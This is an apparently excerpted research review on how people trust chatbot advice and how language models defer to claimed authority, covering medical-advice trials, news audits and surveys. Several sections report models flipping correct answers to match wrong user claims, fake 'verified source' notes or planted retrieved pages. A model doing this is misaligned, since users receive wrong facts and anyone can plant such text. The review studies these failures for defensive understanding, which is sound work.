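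Friendliness has a similar effect to length. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health question of a chatbot that gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that chatty wording makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine that lacks human intuition. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that a warm tone made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers.

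*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labeling a text as written by a human or an AI affects how logical people think it is. In the study, 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. The researchers told some participants that a human had written all the comments, told others that an AI had, told two more groups that one had written them with the other's help, and told the rest nothing. The comments were the same for every group.

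The label made almost no difference to comments with sound reasoning. For fallacious comments, it made a large one:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The human label made people more lenient than they were with no label, but the AI label did not make them harsher. Who wrote a comment has no bearing on whether its reasoning is valid. People who thought a human was the main author also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they read less critically.

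Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels did not significantly change the models' ratings in any pairwise comparison. But the models weren't better judges overall. With no label, people rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.34 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude. So the models would be useful for checking the judgment of a person whom a label might sway, but they would not be a good replacement for a person who doesn't know the author.

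Both the people and the models rated appeals to authority, one of the eight kinds of fallacy, as less logical than appeals to nature, such as the argument that cocaine must be good for you because it is natural. People also rated appeals to authority below false dilemmas, and the models rated them below appeals to tradition.

These ratings are hard to interpret because the study classifies it as a fallacy to insist that a claim is true simply because a genuine expert says so, without other evidence. Its example is citing the biologist Richard Dawkins on evolution. On Walton's account, the expert's word gives the claim some support, and the mistake is to treat it as proof. A participant who called such an argument "somewhat logically accurate" may therefore have been closer to right than the answer key.

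### Members of the public with a medical question

The largest trial of chatbots as medical advisers found problems at almost every step between the model and the user's decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of these searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

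When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means roughly 47% of the control group succeeded, compared with about a third of the people using the models.

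In the transcripts, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked details needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

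An even larger loss came afterwards. When the model mentioned a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answer in about half of the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users kept an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

These participants therefore mostly failed to use correct advice, whereas those in the film experiments followed wrong advice. If they had listed every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have roughly doubled their score for naming a relevant one, but they would also have listed more irrelevant ones. The two groups probably erred differently because Step 3.5 Flash gave people one answer to copy, while the medical chatbots gave several and left them to choose.

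Ordinary benchmarks didn't predict these failures. Models could score over 80% on medical exam questions matched to a scenario even when fewer than 20% of their users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with models that played the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results were almost no help in predicting which scenarios real people would find difficult.

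The trial took place in the autumn of 2024. Today's models know more medicine, and a model that asked about missing symptoms could prevent some of the errors. But users passed over half of the models' good suggestions, and a better model won't help much with that unless it also presents its suggestions differently. The participants were also not ill. A person with a real headache would know whether it came on suddenly without having to look for that detail in a text.

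### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried several ways to help people rely on AI advice more appropriately. They measured different outcomes, so the effects can't be put on one scale:

| Remedy | Effect on trust or caution | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Money for right answers, a charge for wrong ones (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Declining rose by up to 6 percentage points | Rose by 5 to 7 percentage points |
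| Wording that matches the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | People could better tell right answers from wrong ones | No improvement |
| Warning icon (Liao and Sundar) | Trust did not fall | Not tested |
| Button for checking the answer (Liao and Sundar) | Trust fell among those who clicked | Not tested |

Incentives have the clearest effect on accuracy. They recovered about a third of the right answers that people lost because bad advice was available. Shaw and Nave also paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been correct. Performance improved, but wrong advice still lowered it. Incentives are little help to the patient on verapamil, who already has a strong reason to want the right answer.

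Wording that matches a model's confidence is more promising than the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest. They had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure", then looked only at the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People got better at estimating whether the model was right, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. One would expect this when people have no other source to check, since learning that an answer about physics is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one. Outside the experiment, a patient who learns that an answer about two drugs is doubtful can call a pharmacist.

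A warning that people can ignore seems to do very little. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, an icon warning that the information might be wrong didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to see whether evidence backed the answer. Nearly half clicked when it was optional, and some of them may have been more suspicious to begin with. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always check facts and others never do, so an optional button may mainly serve the people who need it least. A required check would reach those who never check, but it would annoy everyone.

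Neither of these experiments with false information can show whether a remedy also makes people reject right advice, which matters a great deal when the adviser is good. Suppose that a warning had made Chanda and colleagues' physicians 10 percentage points less likely to switch to CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They would have kept about 5 more of their own right answers and missed about 17 corrections. In the film experiments, the same warning would have had almost no downside. A remedy that makes people more sceptical of all the adviser's answers is therefore worth having only if the adviser is bad, and people with a good adviser need one that makes them more sceptical of its wrong answers in particular.

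Showing sources ought to do this, and to some extent it does. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But the physicians went too far in both directions:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
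| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 92.0% | 34.8% |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been readier to see support for it. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed to the 11.8-point gain in accuracy.

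Explanations can have an even more lopsided effect. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students may be more vulnerable than the dermatologists because they have less knowledge against which to check a plausible explanation.

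Checking another source is a better test of a chatbot's answer than reading more from the same chatbot. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although this may partly be because careful people both check more and know more.

AI advice that helps people at first may leave them worse off when it is gone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Talking to a chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% at the time, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%, mainly because they missed more of the fake items. Lange's rule was supposed to prevent this kind of decline. The sample is small, but this is one of the few studies to follow people for longer than a single session.

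## Experiments on how models respond to claimed authority

Chatbots receive advice as well as give it. The patient on verapamil might mention that a cardiologist has approved the combination, or the chatbot might find a web page labeled "medically reviewed". Researchers study the effect of such claims much as they study how people respond to advice, by asking the same question with and without the claim and checking which answers change.

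A model can accept a wrong claim because of sycophancy toward its user or because of authority bias. A model shows authority bias when a source's claimed status moves it toward an answer more than the source's reliability justifies. A model that moved toward a good physician's answer only as much as the physician's reliability justified would not be biased.

### The same question with a different endorser

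In the basic experiment, researchers give a model three versions of each question. One has no endorsement, one adds a line in which someone endorses the right answer, and one adds the same line with a wrong answer. If the researchers then change only the endorser's identity, they can attribute any difference in the model's answers to the endorser's claimed status.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 openly available models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with four ranks of endorser in each field. The endorsement gave no reasons. It said only that, for example, a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions right without any endorsement. With one, its accuracy was:

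| Endorser | Endorser right | Endorser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's correct endorsement raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6. The wrong endorsement also made the model more confident, even though most of its answers were now wrong. A student's endorsement lowered accuracy even when the student was right.

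Most of the other models also followed high ranks more than low ones, but the experiment has weaknesses. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models wrote nothing before answering. Their finding that reasoning models were just as susceptible is therefore little evidence about models that can reason first. An added line can also change answers for reasons unrelated to its content. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on the same medical questions rose from 52.3% to 70.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer.

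*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models by adding wrong hints to medical questions they had answered correctly without hints. Hints attributed to a physician cut their accuracy to between 15% and 34%, while the same hints attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. In one case, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that a diabetic patient would have low bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate.

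### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested larger and newer models on trivia questions with two possible answers. The models replied in a sentence instead of picking a letter. Before some questions, the researchers added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn", when the right answer was Uranus. They counted how many of each model's correct answers changed to the wrong one. In a separate comparison, the wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert.

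| Model | Correct answers that flipped | Effect of the expert user, compared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% as large |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% as large |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% as large |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% as large |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | No increase in wrong answers |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither had much effect |

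Stronger wording generally had a stronger effect. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note said that one source suggested it, 21% when the note said it was "strongly suggested", and 67% when the note cited a verified source. All of these notes named the same wrong answer, so the presence of a note can't explain the difference.

Gemini-3.1-Pro's result shows that strong models don't necessarily follow such notes. A model that ignored every note would get the same score, though, so the result doesn't show that Gemini uses sources well. Kumar and Chopra didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the results in the table vary so much that it's hard to guess how those models would do.

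Smaller models differ just as much. In a test reported in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), a claimed senior authority told models that material they had correctly judged unsafe was safe. Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B reversed none.

### How much of the effect comes from authority?

A model that follows a physician's hint might be responding mainly to the hint rather than to the physician's authority. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* by telling three very small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. The professor's opinion had the largest effect, but the dog's had almost exactly the same effect as the friend's. In two of the models, the dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about seven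 or more.

The researchers also told these two models how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its answer should change nothing. If the source is right less often than that, the model should consider the suggested answer less likely. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was zero. Under Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361. It multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds by about half on average.

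These models therefore gave too much weight to bad sources and responded far too little to differences between good and bad ones. They have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so larger models may do better. But *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which pooled results from 56 model versions, found a similar pattern. An expert's argument for a wrong answer changed the model's answer 55% of the time, and a random person's testimonial did so 46% of the time. Social framing that didn't support a wrong answer changed the model's answer less than 1% of the time. Most of the effect came from somebody endorsing the answer, and expert status added less.

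The clearest contrary evidence on the effect of claimed status comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They tested seven older, fairly small models with users who believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

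This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on physicians. Wang and colleagues varied what users said about themselves, while Mammen and colleagues varied the rank of a third person. A model could respond to one and not the other, just as GPT-5.4 followed a verified source but not an expert user. The effect of authority can also depend on the type of claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more prestigious sources moved four models further toward clearly false claims, but further away from claims stated in absolute terms. The effect may also differ between judging an argument and choosing an answer. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, labels attributing a comment to a human or an AI hardly changed how models rated its logic.

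### Why reducing sycophancy may leave deference to sources

Kumar and Chopra looked inside models for evidence of whether sycophancy and deference to sources are the same tendency. If they were, training a model to resist pressure from users would also protect it from being misled by bad documents.

A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kumar and Chopra recorded the average activations when a verified source endorsed a wrong answer and when nobody did. The difference between the two gave them a pattern associated with the source's endorsement. They found a pattern for the expert user's endorsement in the same way. They then removed one pattern at a time while the model answered, and measured the change in wrong answers in percentage points:

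| Model | Pattern removed | When a source endorsed the wrong answer | When a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user pattern made all three models agree less with users but left most of their deference to sources in place. In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source pattern reduced deference to sources but left most of the agreement with users in place. In OLMo-3.1 the separation was only partial, because removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user pattern did.

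The two patterns are very similar. Kumar and Chopra suggest that they share a large part that appears with any endorsement and differ in a small part that depends on who made it. They call this an interpretation and haven't isolated the shared part. In another test, they shifted the activations for a source's endorsement toward those for a user's without changing the text. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how often the models followed a source and a user.

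The method didn't work in every model. In OLMo-2, removing a pattern linked to the model's general role as an assistant reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source pattern did. In Gemma-4, none of the patterns tested gave reliable control. Joswin and colleagues also found that adding an average pattern for a physician's hint to their models' activations had almost no effect, although patterns taken from individual questions reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. So it is unclear whether most models have one general pattern for deferring to sources.

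Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 were hardly swayed by the expert user but often abandoned correct answers when a verified source disagreed. A developer who tested them only for sycophancy would have missed this larger problem.

Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the models still benefited from correct sources after the source pattern was removed, so it isn't yet clear that removing it is a good remedy. A model that ignored every source would ignore correct ones too, such as the Paxlovid leaflet.

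### When a model is right to defer

Kumar and Chopra counted only cases where the model had been right and the source was wrong, so every switch to the source's answer was an error. When a model answers a real question, nobody has checked in advance whether the model or the source is right. A fairer test would measure whether following this kind of source makes the model more accurate overall.

The answer depends on how often the source is right. Suppose that a correct endorsement raises a model's accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *l*. If the source is right with probability *r*, the endorsement helps on average when:

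*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *l*

The source therefore has to be right more often than *l*/(*g* + *l*). For DeepSeek-R1 and the physician, this is 35.6/(38.1 + 35.6), or about 48%. Real physicians should do better than that. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment got 70.8% of questions right on their own. If the physician in the endorsements were right that often, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy would rise from 54% to about 71%. Following the endorsements would still cause many errors, but fewer than it corrected.

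The more accurate a model is without a note, the less a correct note can help and the more a wrong one can hurt. GPT-5.4 got only 7.9% of Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions wrong without a note, so a correct note could raise its accuracy by at most 7.9 points. A wrong note raised its error rate to 49.4%, lowering its accuracy by 41.5 points. Given these results, the source would have to be right at least 84% of the time for its notes to improve GPT-5.4's overall accuracy, and at least 89% of the time to improve Grok-4.20's. A good encyclopedia would probably meet this standard, but an unknown website might not.

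These two models mistakenly treated a description of the source as if it were a track record. The note described the source as "verified", but anyone can type that word, and nothing else in the note supported the claim. If somebody really had verified the source, it would probably be right more than 89% of the time, and following it would be sensible.

Kawada and Kellis (2026) reached a similar conclusion about accuracy in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which reports more than ten million trials with twelve models. The same evidence could make weaker models more accurate and stronger ones less accurate, so no single level of trust in a source is right for every model. They also found that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily if it already assigned that answer a high probability. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more harmful than one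 that makes random mistakes equally often. The break-even figures above don't account for this, so they may be too low for a source that shares the model's errors.

Deferring to a source can be a mistake even when the source is usually reliable. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge proposed solutions to logic problems, and the models correctly rejected some of them. When the researchers presented the same solutions as outside evidence, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. In these cases the model could have checked the answer itself and it had a specific reason to override the source, which is the exception that the track-record argument allows.

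A model should also defer more on questions where it is less sure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied. They then asked again and suggested a different, wrong answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when its earlier answers had all matched and 21.9% when they had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. On medical diagnoses, however, uncertainty made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which switched 16.6% of the time when it had been consistent and 18.1% when it hadn't.

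The researchers' term "pure sycophancy" is too strong for cases where a model changes an answer it had given every time, because that answer can be wrong and the model may then be right to listen to someone else. The models also switched more when the user seemed more expert, unlike the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Switching more for apparent experts would be reasonable if claims of expertise were usually true, but the model has no way to check them.

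### What this means for answers built on retrieved pages

A chatbot that searches the web has to decide which pages to trust. Kumar and Chopra simulated this by putting the verified-source claim in a retrieved document instead of a note. Four models then gave the wrong answer on 41% to 70% of the questions, compared with 83% to 98% when the claim was in a note. In the experiment with the dog, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues found that warning the model not to trust a retrieved passage reduced the effect of a hint in the passage but did not eliminate it.

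A source's format can matter more than who published it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search for sources and write reports. On average, they adopted false conclusions 61.0% of the time from sources with high institutional authority and 46.2% of the time from those with low authority. Format made a bigger difference, with rates of 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% for social media posts. Some of this difference is reasonable, since research papers probably are more reliable than posts on average. But it also means that someone can make a false claim more persuasive to these systems just by formatting it as a paper.

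Repetition can override a model's preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. Most of the models preferred government sources and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all of them preferred it to the government's. When two different users supported a claim that appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's.

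This is backwards, because copying a claim adds no evidence. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by nearly four-fifths.

A developer could limit a chatbot's searches to a set of trustworthy pages. But *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that such a set can't cover every question, and that the open web has material on almost any question but varies in quality. The patient can at least avoid adding to the problem by asking about verapamil and Paxlovid without mentioning that a cardiologist approved the combination.

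## Audits of deployed assistants and surveys of their users

The models in most of these experiments read notes and passages that researchers had written for them. A free chatbot app uses whatever model and search tool the company currently provides, and it finds its own web pages. Auditors test these apps as the public gets them, and pollsters ask users how much they trust the apps and what they do with the answers.

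### How 271 journalists graded news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports the largest audit of this kind, a study of how assistants handle news by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches and were not chosen to cause errors.

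Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- Are the facts and any direct quotations accurate?
- Do the sources support the claims?
- Does the answer keep opinion apart from fact?
- Does it add a slant that the broadcaster's own reporting lacks?
- Does it give a non-expert enough context?

An answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

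The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual error (excluding quotations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The 45% figure is too high for three of these products and far too low for Gemini. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but did not make serious factual errors more often than the others. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable, such as "according to" a broadcaster with no link to that broadcaster. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%.

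The test may have caused some of this. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster instead of linking to it. Few ordinary users would ask for that.

Many of the factual errors were claims that were no longer true. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity made a different kind of error when GPB, a Georgian broadcaster, asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. An arguer who reasoned this way would fail Walton's opinion question, since GPB had expressed no opinion.

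The BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024, in which 51% of answers had a significant issue. In its part of the new study, the share fell to 37%, even though it used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity instead of the paid ones. Part of the improvement may come from easier questions, because the second set probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

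The full study doesn't seem to have been repeated in 2026. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, said in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the figures from October 2025. Those figures describe models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are a poor estimate of how often the assistants of late 2026 make mistakes.

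A newer audit suggests that the same kinds of error persist. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different ones.

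### Do the cited pages support the claims?

A link helps a user check an answer only if the page behind it supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audits AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which gather sources and write reports. It measures this support in two ways. *Citation accuracy* is the share of an answer's citations that lead to a page supporting the statement. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes.

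In the worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources support the answer's statements in ten places, and the answer cites four of these, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Low accuracy wastes the time of users who open links, while low thoroughness leaves them without links for claims that one of the sources would have confirmed.

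The sources that AI assistants cite often don't fully support their statements. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models that search the web, cites an earlier audit in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of the cited statements, and other research in which up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts statements and the second counts whole answers. If each statement has a 51.5% chance of full support and the statements are independent, an answer with just three of them will lack full support 86% of the time.

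A citation audit measures how well users can check an answer, not how often the answer is right. In the EBU study, Gemini had very poor sourcing but ordinary accuracy. An answer can also be wrong even though its source is easy to check. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

According to *Verified Misguidance*, earlier studies found that people consider an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it. Perplexity attached 19 links to one answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that don't support the claims.

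Audits of citations can also be wrong, especially when software does the checking. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing that existed online. A recheck prompted by a reader's question found that errors in the audit had produced the 17% figure, though some of the references were still fabricated.

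### Why audits and benchmarks give different error rates

The best models got 96% to 98% of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single try. It would be a mistake to set this beside the EBU's 45% and conclude that models do much worse outside the laboratory, because the two tests count different things as failures. The EBU's own data give very different failure rates for the same 2,709 answers:

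| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A significant factual error | 17% |
| A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, even a minor one | 48% |
| Any issue of any kind | 81% |

(The rows about facts again leave out quotations.) Most benchmarks mark only whether the final answer is right, not whether it lacks a source or enough context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which a benchmark of short answers would miss.

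An answer's length also affects how likely it is to be completely accurate. In the study of cancer drugs, an average of 92.7% of what Copilot stated was accurate, while the journalists rated only 53% of its news answers completely accurate. These results are closer than they look because the first is for individual statements and the second is for whole answers. If each statement has a 92.7% chance of being right, an answer with eight independent statements has about a 55% chance of containing no mistake.

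The choice of questions has an equally large effect. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor could get almost any result between these two by changing the mix of questions.

An error rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The EBU study had no such comparison, so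 it can't show that people who avoid chatbots are better informed. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for an audience, so there is good reason to want audits from organizations without that conflict of interest.

Auditors usually test the free default version of a product, which can raise the error rate, but let it search the web, which can lower it. Products also change faster than auditors can publish. By the time the EBU's report came out in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to a basic form of GPT-5.

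### What users say about trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 13% use them for news. More people, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% aren't sure whether they have. Many people therefore get answers from a language model without choosing to ask one.

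For health, people seem to value chatbots more for convenience than for accuracy. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked 5,111 adults in October 2025 to rate the sources they use:

| Source | Extremely or very accurate | Extremely or very convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 49% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 59% |
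| AI chatbots | 18% | 48% |
| Social media | 7% | 40% |

Most chatbot users (58%) rated the information "somewhat accurate", the middle option. Yet in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 95% of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, and 47% found it extremely or very helpful.

These views are compatible, because a chatbot that gives a patient the right question to ask a doctor has helped even if part of its answer was wrong. But the same survey found riskier uses. A quarter of all US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A falsely reassuring answer could keep some of these people at home when they need treatment.

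### Trusting, checking and acting

Stated trust is a poor guide to what people do next. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 (19%) said they had cross-checked the information, while 30 (48%) had followed the advice, so at least 18 people followed it without cross-checking.

The participants trusted all types of online source about equally, but they were less likely to follow advice from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. They also cross-checked chatbots less than those other sources. Some may not have checked because they never meant to act on the answer, but at least 18 acted on an answer without checking it, which is more worrying.

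The 19% is also imprecise because it comes from only 63 chatbot users. In a random sample of that size, it would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 30%. These users weren't a random sample, since they were crowd workers, who spend more time online than most people.

News readers don't seem to check much more. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. So most unsupported citations will go unnoticed. Journalists in the EBU study said that working through a single answer could take hours, so checking everything isn't realistic, but the patient on verapamil has to check only one claim.

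Self-reports omit most of the information needed to judge reliance. People may forget that they checked, or say they checked because it sounds responsible. "Cross-checked" could mean reading a drug label or asking another chatbot. Most importantly, Yun and Bickmore had no record of whether the advice was right. The 30 people who followed it may all have received good advice, making their reliance harmless, or some may have received bad advice and been lucky to avoid injury. Only controlled experiments can distinguish between these cases.

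The wording of a question can change the result even more than people's memories do. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, puts trust in chatbots' answers in the UK at 6%, citing the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. People may well trust a program to shorten a text but not to answer a question, which is a likelier explanation than such a large fall in trust within a year.

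Pew's survey results on using chatbots for health are also hard to compare. In October 2025, 22% of Americans got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, or 40% including those who did so "rarely". In June 2026, 34% said they ever used chatbots for one of eight health reasons. The lower figure doesn't show that use fell, because the later question went only to people who had already said they use chatbots, according to the published questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026).

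### Does trust follow accuracy?

Trust is calibrated if it is higher where a source is more accurate. Americans' trust looks broadly reasonable, since they rate doctors above health websites and both far above social media. It is less clear whether chatbots deserve to rank so far below websites, because the survey answer "somewhat accurate" doesn't correspond to any error rate that auditors could check.

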